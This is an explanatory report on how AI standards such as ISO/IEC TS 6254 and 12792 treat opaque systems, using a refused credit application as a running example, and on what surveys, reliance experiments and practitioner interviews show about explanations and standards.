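# AI standards and opaque systems: what they can make transparent or explainable, and what practitioners expect of them

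## What makes an AI system opaque, and what is a standard?

An AI system is opaque when nobody can work out from its structure how it reaches an output, even with full access to it. Many machine-learning models are opaque, and businesses use them to score, rank and reject people. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to make, describe or check something, from a plug to a way of running a company. Standards bodies have begun to publish standards for AI, including some on how to describe a system to the people it concerns and how to explain what it does.

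Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model from a software vendor. When someone applies for €15,000, the lender sends the application data to the vendor's server, which returns a score of 540. The lender's policy is to refuse anything under 580. The applicant wants to know what counted against them and whether some change would have altered the result. The loan officer has to decide whether to trust the score or override it. An auditor who arrives months later cares less about this one applicant than about whether the model treats similar people alike and whether the lender's records support its claims. The vendor's engineer wants to know whether the 540 points to a fault in the model and, if so, where.

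The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC), which publish their information-technology standards jointly, make similar distinctions. Their specification on explainability, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), describes how developers use explanations to find and fix bugs, users to decide how far to rely on a system, and service providers to show that they comply with the law. Because these purposes differ, an explanation that suits one group can be useless to another.

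### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell's paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three sources of opacity because they need different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which extends her scheme from algorithms to AI governance, lists them as deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who do not), and the opacity that machine-learning algorithms produce at scale.

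Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity to deal with. If the vendor treats the list of inputs as a trade secret, the lender cannot know whether the model uses postcodes. Disclosing the list solves this for whoever receives it. But ISO/IEC warn that inappropriate disclosure can breach security, privacy or confidentiality requirements, and a vendor may reasonably fear that applicants who know exactly how a score works will learn to game it. A common compromise is to show the auditor everything under a confidentiality agreement, which leaves the applicant no better informed.

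Disclosure alone does not make a system understandable to people who lack technical expertise. The loan officer could receive the source code and the full technical documentation and still not understand the system. Someone has to translate the material, train the officer, or write a separate account for people who do not read code.

A model's scale can make it opaque even to engineers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as systems, but adds that "illiteracy" is too narrow a word for the human side. Some people who could in principle understand a model cannot do so in practice, because it has too many nodes, connections and weights to examine fully. The paper argues that machine learning often brings opacity in principle as well, since the system itself forms the patterns and sets the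 weights. Publishing every weight of the credit model would end the secrecy but would not remove this difficulty.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides the subject differently from Burrell. It distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, "standard" opacity, which comes from the processing method, and "deep" opacity, which concerns what information the data contain and how well that holds up when new methods or data arrive. Shallow opacity roughly matches Burrell's secrecy, and standard opacity matches her opacity of scale, also roughly. Deep opacity has no obvious counterpart in her list. For example, a lender's records may contain facts that the applicant never meant to reveal and that only a later technique could extract. According to the paper, avoiding standard and deep opacity would require massive changes in data science, in particular giving up identifiable data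 altogether. A lender cannot do that and still score individuals. Burrell's division is more useful for the refused loan because it shows where asking the vendor for more documents will help.

### Closed boxes and opaque boxes

People call both kinds of difficulty a "black box", which ISO/IEC list as a synonym for two separate terms. A system is a *closed box* when outsiders can obtain only its outputs programmatically, and an *opaque box* when it lacks intrinsic interpretability. In a late draft of TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) define intrinsic interpretability as the property of a model that holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". They add in a note that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify.

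The bought model is a closed box to the lender, who sees only the data that go in and the number that comes out. The vendor's engineer can see inside the model, but it is still opaque. A model can also be closed without being opaque. If the vendor's server held only a one-page table of points, with so many subtracted for a missed payment and so many added for ten years in one job, the lender could understand the model as soon as the vendor handed over the page. A large language model whose weights anyone can download is the opposite case, because it is open but opaque. A lender negotiating a contract should therefore find out which kind of model it is buying, since a clause granting access will not make an opaque model any less opaque.

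### Transparency and explainability

ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines *transparency* as the property that appropriate information about a system is communicated to relevant stakeholders. This information can cover the system's features, performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and labelling protocols. TS 6254 takes the definition from an older vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, but changes "made available" to "communicated". The change matters to the refused applicant, because a vendor that posts a technical document somewhere on its website has made information available but has probably not communicated anything.

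*Explainability* is the property that enables a given human audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Any claim that a system is explainable must therefore specify who is supposed to understand it.

A system can be transparent without being explainable, and vice versa. Suppose the vendor supplies everything on the list above: where the training data came from, how often the model errs and for which groups, and what it is and isn't for. The lender can then judge whether the product suits its customers. The final draft of ISO/IEC 12792, a standard on transparency, gives this as an example of what transparency lets a customer do, along with helping an auditor assess whether a system conforms to requirements (ISO/IEC, 2025). But the system is still not explainable if nobody at the lender or the vendor can tell the applicant why the score was 540.

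If the officer uses the one-page table of points instead, they can read off the reasons for any refusal in half a minute. But the vendor will not disclose what data it used to set the points, how well they predict default, or whether anyone tested them on people with short credit histories. The system's behaviour is explainable, but a careful buyer lacks much of the information they need.

Not everyone separates the two ideas. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven documents, including ISO/IEC 22989, the EU's AI Act and IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical concerns in system design. All except IEEE 7000 treat the explanation of outputs as one dimension of transparency, and no two have completely compatible conceptions of transparency. They also differ over whom it is for. Only four explicitly mention testing or auditing organisations. Nearly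 all include people who are affected by a system but do not use it, such as the loan applicant, but ISO/IEC 22989 does not. TS 6254 does give these "AI subjects" their own heading. A promise of "transparency" in a contract therefore means little until the parties specify who is to receive what information.

### Rationales and justifications

An explanation can also be clear but unrelated to how the system worked. The late draft of TS 6254 addresses this by distinguishing two kinds of reasons for a decision. A *rationale* identifies one or more causes as having affected the system's decision process. A *justification* is information, or an analysis of it, that is sufficient to choose the decision, without assuming which causes affected the system.

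A rationale for refusing the loan might be that three changes of address in two years lowered the score below the cut-off. This is a claim about the model, so it is false if the addresses did not affect the score. A justification might be that repayments on existing debts already take up 48% of the applicant's income, which is enough to refuse a loan of this size. This can be true of the applicant, and sound lending practice, even if the model gave the debts no weight.

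ISO/IEC define an explanation as the result of expressing either one in a way that humans can understand, so a vendor could meet the definition of explainability with justifications alone. An applicant who pays off a debt because of such an explanation, applies again and gets another 540 would have good reason to feel misled. The justification lacks *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation identifies what really caused the output. The draft has a related term, behavioural accuracy, for how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. An explanation can score well on behavioural accuracy and still be unfaithful. For example, if heavily indebted applicants also tend to move often, a rule about debt will predict most of the refusals that a model bases on addresses.

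ISO/IEC also distinguish *local* explanations, which describe how a model produced a single prediction, from *global* ones, which describe how it produces predictions in general. The applicant needs a local explanation, while the auditor mostly needs a global one.

Explanations of the loan decision come in a few common forms. *Feature attribution* attributes part of the output to each input, for instance 35 points lost to existing debt and 20 gained from income. A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to differ for the result to change, for instance that with €200 a month less in repayments, the score would have reached 580. *Written reasons* give the grounds for the refusal in ordinary sentences, which may come from a loan officer or a language model. Attributions and counterfactuals are usually *post hoc*, meaning that someone produces them by analysing the model after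 its training. ISO/IEC caution that the features used in attribution may not be the inputs a person typed in, because several layers of processing can come between them. An applicant who entered their income and rent may therefore receive an explanation in terms of a ratio they have never seen.

### What a standard is

In their drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, an introduction for the general public, explains consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. If AI vendors as a group firmly opposed a disclosure rule, that would presumably count as such opposition, as would consumer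 bodies' objections to a weak rule.

ISO is a non-governmental network of national standards bodies, one for each country. Experts from industry, government, consumer groups, trade unions and universities draft its standards in committees. SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, handles AI and prepared TS 6254. In Europe, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC have their own AI committee, JTC 21, which collaborated with SC 42 on ISO/IEC 12792; ISO/IEC (2025) published that standard in November. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, writes standards independently of these bodies. Developing a standard took about three years on average when ISO wrote its introduction in the early 2010s, and IEEE 7000 took five. Genovesi and colleagues point out that most of the documents they compared date from before large language models with a wide impact reached the market.

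A standard's demands depend on its verbs. "Shall" marks a *requirement*, which must be met to claim conformance. "Should" marks a *recommendation*, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without excluding others. The IEEE's style manual also reserves "shall" for mandatory requirements, in its chapter *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*. The type of document matters too. TS 6254 is a Technical Specification, a step short of an International Standard. ISO/IEC publish Technical Specifications when, for example, support or consensus is lacking or the subject is still under technical development. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, though the stated scope of TS 6254 is to describe methods and provide guidance on them.

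Requirements for opaque systems are hard to write because ISO/IEC allow only those that someone can verify objectively. Their drafting rules forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective, so "The system shall give an adequate explanation of each refusal" would fail. "The system shall record the five inputs with the largest attribution for each refusal" would pass, since an auditor can check the log, but a vendor could comply even if those inputs had not caused the refusal. ISO/IEC also prefer requirements about performance to requirements about design. A standard for a table, for example, should specify the stability and strength the table must show under test, not that it have four wooden legs. Recording five inputs is a design requirement. To write a performance requirement for explanations, a committee needs a test that tells faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. For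 complex products, the rules allow a standard to specify how to measure performance and require the supplier to provide a list of the resulting data, but not where health and safety are concerned.

No ISO or IEC document obliges anyone to follow it unless a contract or law requires it. The lender can write ISO/IEC 12792 into the purchase contract, and the vendor must then provide the information the contract specifies. Customers or investors can also insist on a certificate, which a certification body issues after a *conformity assessment*, a check that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. An assessor can check little against a standard that only makes suggestions. ISO describes three ways laws can refer to standards. A law can name a particular edition, point to the latest edition, or presume that a product complies with the law if it meets a listed standard. The EU takes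 this last approach with its harmonised standards. Leaving the detail to technical committees can make the rules themselves more opaque, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts this translation of norms through standards bodies as a source of opacity that Burrell's scheme did not cover.

A recommendation worded with "should" may be treated as more binding than its drafters intended. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warn that if a claim arises, judges and contractual partners could conclude that a company knew of the recommendation and had to follow it. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out. A lender that ignored the guidance in TS 6254 would have broken no rule, but might still have to explain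 its decision to a court.

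## Why do businesses ask for explanations, and do explanations serve them?

Half of the financial firms in a recent worldwide survey use some method to explain what their AI models do, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The centre collected 628 replies to online questionnaires between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 352 came from financial firms, 146 from companies that sell AI to them, and 130 from regulators and central banks. More than half of the financial firms were at least piloting AI to model credit risk, so many of them could face the same questions as the lender that refused the loan.

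### Who wants explanations and who acts

Regulators want explanations more than firms do. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of regulators called explainability important or critical to their objectives, though more than half of these said it was not the only factor. When asked for their top five risks, 56% of regulators and 37% of firms listed model opacity and lack of explainability. The two groups differed more on this than on any other risk. Far more firms listed data privacy (74%) and unreliable outputs (70%), including hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

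More firms use explanation methods (50%) than rank opacity among their top risks (37%). The two figures are hard to compare because firms could pick only five risks, so some that worry about explainability may have left it out. A firm could also presumably report using a method if it had applied one to a single model. Another 27% of firms said they used no method, and 23% were unsure or thought the question did not apply to them. That 23% is surprising, because the respondents were senior managers and technology leads with direct knowledge of their firm's AI. Among AI vendors, 52% rated their financial clients as having little or no expertise with explanation tools, and only 7% rated their expertise as high.

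The figure was higher in an earlier British survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It found that 81% of firms using AI used some explanation method, and that over half used three or more. The most popular method was feature importance (72%), which ranks inputs by how much they matter to the model, followed by Shapley values (64%), a kind of feature attribution that considers all possible combinations of inputs.

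Part of the gap between 81% and 50% comes from who was counted. The Bank's figure covers only firms that already use AI, which made up three quarters of the 118 that replied. As a share of all 118, it falls to about 61%. The Cambridge figure seems to include firms that do not use AI. Also, 37% of the firms in the Cambridge sample employ fewer than 50 people, while banks were the largest group in the Bank's survey.

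A firm could have an explainability method without fully understanding its models. In the same British survey, only 34% of firms that used AI or planned to said they completely understood the AI technologies in their operations, while 46% said they partially understood them. The Bank attributes this largely to models bought from third parties. In addition, 79% of firms said that the need for appropriate transparency and explainability constrained their use of AI to some extent, and 16% called it a large constraint.

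The Bank of England and the FCA have since run a fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which about 100 firms completed in full. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Financial Times coverage, gives some of the results. Third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, and 81% of firms rely mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. Only 24% say they understand these third-party systems in depth, so a lender that cannot explain a credit score it bought is not unusual.

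Figures for other industries are less specific. For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. For nearly every type of AI risk, more respondents considered it relevant than were working to reduce it. Nearly 60% said that gaps in knowledge and training were the main barrier to responsible AI practices, up from about 50% a year earlier. McKinsey's larger general survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reached 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and lists explainability among the risks that organisations are trying to mitigate.

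McKinsey sells advice on these problems, which is a reason to treat its conclusions with some care. Its trust survey found that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI were far more likely to profit from AI, and McKinsey concluded that such spending enables value. But large, successful companies can afford to spend more on both AI and responsible AI, so the correlation is weak evidence that the spending pays off.

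### Language models and agents

Companies are also adopting AI agents, which use language models to plan and carry out several steps on their own. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. An agent may query a database, draft a letter and update a customer's file before anyone looks at its work, so explaining only its last step would leave out much of what a reviewer needs.

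Businesses' trust in AI agents has not kept pace with their use. In a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS, nearly 90% said that agents played some part in their organisation's decisions. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that only 66% trusted agentic AI, while about three quarters trusted generative AI more broadly. These figures measure confidence rather than understanding. An executive can trust a system without knowing how it works, and learning more about it may give them reason to distrust it.

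Financial firms seem to manage the risk mostly by limiting what agents may do. 凤凰网 reports that 80% of firms in the latest British survey had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Opacity is probably only one reason for these limits. In McKinsey's trust survey, nearly two thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to scaling up agents.

### What the people who build the systems say

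Surveys can count explanation methods but reveal little about what people want from them. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners for 35 to 55 minutes each. Eight were data scientists, and the others included system architects, a safety expert and someone responsible for AI ethics. They came from 11 companies, nine of them German. Most worked for firms that supply AI to others, so in the loan case they would work for the vendor.

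The practitioners defined explainability differently. Five described it in terms of transparency and trust, while others spoke of understanding how a system reaches a decision, gaining insight into the model, or keeping it safe and unbiased. Their answers often reflected their jobs. A data engineer wanted predictions decoded in a user-friendly way, whereas an architect working on autonomous driving wanted someone to be able to describe what happens inside the black box. The answers differed even though the interviewers had shown the practitioners slides about explainable AI just beforehand, which may have influenced what they said.

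The most common difficulty, mentioned by ten of the 14, was communicating with people who lack technical training. One called the knowledge gap "the biggest gripe in the industry". Seven complained that there was no standardised approach, so they had to decide case by case what to explain and how. Six struggled to understand the models themselves. Fewer mentioned winning users' trust, the computation needed to explain large systems, and keeping explanations relevant as the data change.

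The same pattern appears in their tools. Several practitioners gave technical colleagues explanations based on Shapley values or LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate an opaque model's behaviour around a single case. They had no comparable method for end users. Some built dashboards, drew plots or translated the results into plain language, and some had no standard practice. A team is therefore likely to improvise any explanation it gives a loan applicant.

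The practitioners also described drawbacks of explainability, and nine mentioned security and privacy. One said that a detailed explanation of why a system flagged a car-insurance claim as fraudulent would help the next fraudster avoid detection. The lender's vendor similarly worries that applicants will learn to game the score.

Seven said that explainability reduced accuracy because they had to replace a complex model with a simpler one. One said that "better explainability leads to poor results." They were describing their experience, and Habiba and colleagues did not measure the loss. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also describes complex models as better performers, but notes that some critics want firms to use only models that are interpretable by design. A lender can ask the vendor to test a simple points table and the opaque model on the same past loans, and then decide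 whether the difference in defaults is worth the loss of clarity.

The study is based on interviews with 14 people recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and referrals, so it can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. None of them were loan officers or applicants. The practitioners' descriptions of what end users need are based on requests that reached them, often through a client or a manager.

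### Four purposes

The interviews and surveys suggest that businesses want explanations mainly to find faults, persuade staff to use a system, answer customers and satisfy auditors.

An engineer looking for a fault needs a rationale rather than a justification, but the rationale can be technical and hard to read. Suppose the vendor's engineer sees that "months at current address" took 60 points off the applicant's score, far more than usual. The engineer checks the data and finds that the lender's form sends years where the model expects months, so eight years at one address looks like eight months. The explanation led the engineer to the fault even though it didn't include anything about units. It could also have been partly wrong and done little harm, because the engineer can test it by changing the input and running the model again. Three of the 14 practitioners valued explanations for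 debugging in this way.

Using explanations to persuade staff is more awkward. A vendor may offer explanations because loan officers ignore a score on its own, and a manager may judge the explanations by whether officers start to follow the scores. By that measure, an explanation that makes officers accept every score succeeds completely. But the lender needs officers to follow the score when it is right and override it when it is wrong. To help them do this, explanations of right scores must differ noticeably from explanations of wrong ones.

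A refused applicant needs a short explanation in ordinary language that they can act on or dispute. If the reason given is a missed payment in March, the applicant can produce a bank statement showing that they paid. The explanation also has to be faithful to how the system reached its decision, because otherwise acting on it may achieve nothing.

Auditors and supervisors need explanations that are consistent across thousands of cases and that others can reproduce. They also want to know about the model as a whole, such as whether it relies on an input that stands in for ethnicity. Project Noor, which the Bank for International Settlements is developing with the FCA and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, aims to give supervisors their own tools for testing the transparency, fairness and robustness of models that banks use. Nolens and Lee, writing about the project in the Cambridge report,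 say that workshop participants found some maturity in the use of explanation methods but no standardised practice or common "supervisory language". If two banks explain similar models differently, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether the models differ or only the explanations do.

### Do explanations lead people to rely on AI when they should?

Many businesses hope that explanations will help staff tell good AI advice from bad. Researchers test this by giving people a task, such as pricing a flat, and advice from an AI whose errors the researchers know. They compare people who saw explanations with people who did not. Following wrong advice is called *over-reliance*, and rejecting correct advice is called *under-reliance*.

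Researchers have to measure how often people follow correct recommendations separately from how often they follow wrong ones, because total accuracy can stay the same when both change. Suppose a model recommends approval or refusal for 100 applicants and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, a loan officer follows 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. By overriding the other 10 wrong ones, the officer gets 82 decisions right. With explanations, the officer follows 76 of the correct recommendations and overrides only 6 of the wrong ones, which again makes 82 right decisions. The lender might see that the officer now follows the model 90 times instead of 82 and conclude that trust has improved. But the officer makes no more correct decisions than before and accepts four more of the model's mistakes.

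*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw the model's full workings (its inputs and the weight it gave each one), while others saw only its predictions. The model was also presented as using either two inputs or eight. The predictions were the same in every case, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

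People who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. The explanation was completely faithful, because the model was simple enough to show in full. This matters for standards because explanations of opaque models may not be faithful, and fixing that would not by itself make people better at catching errors.

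Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only where the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would raise their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from a law-school entrance test. People working with the AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase this benefit, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

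*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall against the better of the two was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, showed more promise. Whether the AI provided an explanation did not significantly affect how well the combination did.

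This average covers very different explanations and tasks, so some kinds of explanation may still help. The standard is also demanding, because it compares each combination of person and AI with the better of the two alone. A lender that must keep a person in the process for legal or commercial reasons would care more about whether the person does better with the AI than without it, and the review found that people clearly did. But the review does not support a vendor's promise that explanations will improve its customers' decisions.

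Most of those experiments used predictive models. Language models produce explanations much more fluently, and people like these explanations. Habiba and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) in which doctors, other healthcare professionals and policymakers strongly preferred explanations in the form of a conversation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model, whose answers sometimes came with explanations in the form of supporting details. The explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

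Length alone may have a similar effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy when it gave its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A loan officer who reads three well-written paragraphs on why an applicant is a bad risk should not take the quality of the writing as evidence that the score is right.

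### When explanations do help

Some researchers think these failures have more to do with effort than with explanations as such. Checking an explanation takes work, and people skip it if accepting the AI's answer is easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. Over-reliance also fell when people had more money at stake. On easy mazes the explanations helped little, since people could check the answer just as quickly without them.

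Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it to the exit, but a loan officer cannot check a prediction of default in this way. A default may take years to happen, and if the lender refuses the loan, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have defaulted. The officer can still check the facts behind the prediction. If an explanation shows that the applicant lost 35 points because of a car loan, and a letter in the file proves that they repaid it in June, the officer has good grounds to override the score. It is much harder to judge whether 35 points was the right penalty for a car loan. Explanations are therefore more likely to help the lender's staff catch wrong data than wrong reasoning.

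The content of an explanation matters too. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on incorrect answers when the language model provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources, and a contradiction gives them a reason to be suspicious. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at judging which answers were correct when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence. For a credit score, this might mean telling the officer that the model was trained on few applicants with this employment history, which a list of inputs and points would not show.

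Another approach is to change when people see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose ingredients to make meals healthier with advice from a simulated AI. In some versions, people had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. They most helped people who enjoy thinking hard about problems.

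Experiments like these mostly use online volunteers on short tasks with little at stake. An officer with ten years of experience may know better when to be suspicious, or may be too busy to read explanations at all. A lender can test whether explanations help its own officers by adding past applications with known errors to their ordinary work and counting how many errors they catch with and without explanations. Asking the officers which version they prefer would be easier but could mislead. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

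## What do practitioners expect standards to do for them?

In interviews with Habiba and colleagues, several practitioners complained that they had no standardised way to explain AI systems. In *Operationalizing Transparency and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence through Standardization*, Tamminen (2022) asked people at 11 Finnish organisations what they would want from such a standard and what might stop them from adopting it.

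For this study, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Tamminen approached 23 organisations and interviewed one person from each of the 11 that took part. The interviews took place online in January and February 2022 and lasted 25 to 57 minutes. The interviewees included the head of AI at a financial-services firm, an analytics lead in healthcare, a government data scientist, a director at an insurer and several consultants. One interviewee was a director of standardisation, who was unlikely to be neutral about the value of standards.

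Tamminen coded the transcripts in the interviewees' own terms, grouped similar statements into themes, and combined the themes into broader categories. Some themes come from a single person, so the results show what practitioners may expect but not how many of them expect it. Few AI standards existed at the time, and Tamminen avoided basing the interviews on any of them, so the interviewees mostly described hopes and worries, often drawn from their experience with standards in other fields.

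### Acceptance and risk

Tamminen divides the needs for transparency and explainability into two groups. The first is about making AI acceptable to the people who use it or live with its results. One consultant noticed that when developers neglect transparency or think of it only afterwards, the client's experts don't trust or use the finished system, so the client's money is wasted. The healthcare analytics lead wanted diagnostic software to show which part of an image suggested a disease, so a doctor could check it.

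The head of AI at a company that automates accounting said that customers want to use AI when they understand it or think they do, and that the illusion of understanding is very important. That illusion might be enough to persuade customers to accept AI, but the experiments on reliance suggest that it would not help a loan officer notice a wrong score.

The second group of needs is about managing risk. The same consultant mentioned Svea Ekonomi, a lender that had started using an automatic credit-decision system without, in the consultant's view, fully considering whether its criteria were relevant and legal. The consultant saw this mainly as a risk to reputation, and added that people refused a loan or a visa now demand reasons much more often than five years earlier. The healthcare lead was more worried about a missed diagnosis, and wanted to be able to find out afterwards what the software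 had overlooked.

### Who is owed the most explanation?

The interviewees wanted deeper explanations for some uses of AI than for others. The consultant who mentioned Svea Ekonomi saw no need for a company to make public declarations about AI that adjusts settings deep inside an industrial process, but thought transparency was important wherever AI affects people. Another consultant thought black-box models should not be used in public and social services without an explanation framework around them. The head of AI at the financial-services firm said it had chosen to make financial decisions about customers with fixed rules instead of AI, because it could then explain those decisions.

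On this view, the refused applicant is owed a fuller explanation than the operator of a paper mill. How much explanation a system needs depends on who bears the consequences, so a controller that could injure the mill's workers would need more than one that could only waste pulp.

Yet four interviewees saw little demand for explanations from consumers, even though consumers are owed the most explanation. The head of AI in financial services was surprised by how rarely the subject came up in customer feedback. The head of AI at the accounting company said that customers don't ask for explanations because they don't know they want them. A committee that set the depth of explanation by what customers currently request would probably set it too low.

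### Five roles for a standard

Tamminen uses these answers to derive five roles that standards could play: facilitator, validator, supporter, business enhancer and necessary evil. Each role requires different content, and some roles conflict with each other.

As a *facilitator*, a standard makes it easier to deal with customers, partners and foreign markets. A telecommunications manager recalled that a mobile phone legal in Europe could once be illegal in the United States or China, and wanted AI products to avoid the same problem. Someone at an energy company thought new employees would settle in faster if every employer documented its models in the same way. A facilitating standard needs common definitions and a fixed list of facts to give about each model. The head of AI in financial services suggested making such a list a minimum that companies could add to. The lender could use the list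 to compare two vendors' credit models line by line.

A standard acts as a *validator* when a company uses it to prove that its system is sound. The accounting company wanted to show tax authorities and auditors that it had developed and controlled its AI properly, and its head of AI said it would adopt such a standard immediately. This role requires the most of drafters, who have to specify the tests, the evidence and the passing result. The healthcare lead also wanted national or international reference data, so that buyers could compare how rival products perform on the same cases. The equivalent for testing explanations would be a set of models for which the testers already know what caused each output.

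The *supporter* role is to specify the practical steps a company must take to fulfil each legal duty. The government data scientist complained that EU law allows organisations to process anonymised data but does not give technical requirements for anonymising it. The interviewee from the energy company pointed out that a more detailed law leaves fewer gaps for the standard to fill.

One consultant thought that experts should interpret the law for this purpose, and that it could not be "a democratic challenge by a citizen". That is reasonable for deciding how to test anonymisation. It is less convincing for deciding how much a lender must tell an applicant it has refused, because the answer depends partly on how to weigh the applicant's interests against the lender's, and engineers have no special authority on that.

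A *business enhancer* improves a company's own work or market position. Eight interviewees saw standards as a guide to good practice, and several wanted a checklist covering things such as responsibilities, documentation and version control. The healthcare lead preferred a broad checklist that makes developers think about each point without prescribing how to deal with it. Such a checklist would suit a team trying to improve, but it would be of little use as a validator because an auditor could confirm only that somebody had thought about explanations.

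Companies also hoped for a better reputation, which would require a certificate or mark that customers recognise. One consultant expected this advantage to fade within about five years, as customers came to take responsible AI for granted. The head of AI at the accounting company hoped that national standards, which can be difficult to understand, would make it harder for start-ups and American companies to enter the market. Nobody else mentioned this benefit, and it contradicts the facilitator role. A company with this aim has a reason to argue for complicated rules when it sits on a drafting committee.

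The interviewees were largely positive about standards, but they also saw them as a *necessary evil* that brings paperwork, is hard to interpret and may restrict innovation. Drafters could reduce these problems by matching the requirements to the risk and writing them so that a small team can follow them without hiring a consultant.

### Law and money before ethics

Tamminen concludes that laws and financial incentives do more than ethics to make companies adopt these standards. Six interviewees named legal obligation as a reason to adopt them, and three mentioned fines. An IT consultant said that companies, especially growing ones, would rather spend on "offence", such as new products, than on "defence", such as avoiding fines. The value of a voluntary standard is hard to calculate unless the alternative is a fine large enough to bankrupt the company. Another consultant said that a typical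 data-science team might have three people, who are already fully occupied and cannot take on anything new unless the law requires it.

Even a fine may not make a company comply. One consultant thought that a very profitable company with dubious values could decide to pay the fine, and suspected that some companies already do this with parts of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Managers usually have reason to present their motives as nobler than they are, so it is credible when they say that money matters more than ethics. But the interviewees were often talking about companies in general and predicting how they would react to standards that mostly did not exist yet. They also did not dismiss ethics entirely. One described internal debates about machine learning that could pressure a company to be more transparent, and another thought that the few pioneers were acting on their values.

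Five interviewees also mentioned cost as a barrier, and the government data scientist expected to have to pay for outside expertise just to interpret a standard. Two worried about revealing trade secrets. The head of AI in financial services did not know how to describe a model meaningfully to consumers without revealing what makes it better than competitors' models.

The healthcare lead said that standards could draw commercial development in pathology towards software that counts cells, because its accuracy is easy to check, and away from more unusual tools whose value is harder to test. Something similar could happen with explanations if a standard favoured whatever is easiest to measure.

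### The view from people who build the systems

*AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, seems at first to contradict the finding about law. The study surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed seven more. The 48 survey respondents who ranked 12 motives for working on transparency put legal compliance and audits last. Their main motives were to debug models and make them more accurate.

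However, Tamminen asked what would make an organisation adopt a standard, while the Mozilla study asked people already working on transparency why they did so. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal during the Mozilla study, and without a legal duty, engineers worked on transparency mainly because it helped them with their own jobs. One builder said, much as the Finnish consultants did, that management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory.

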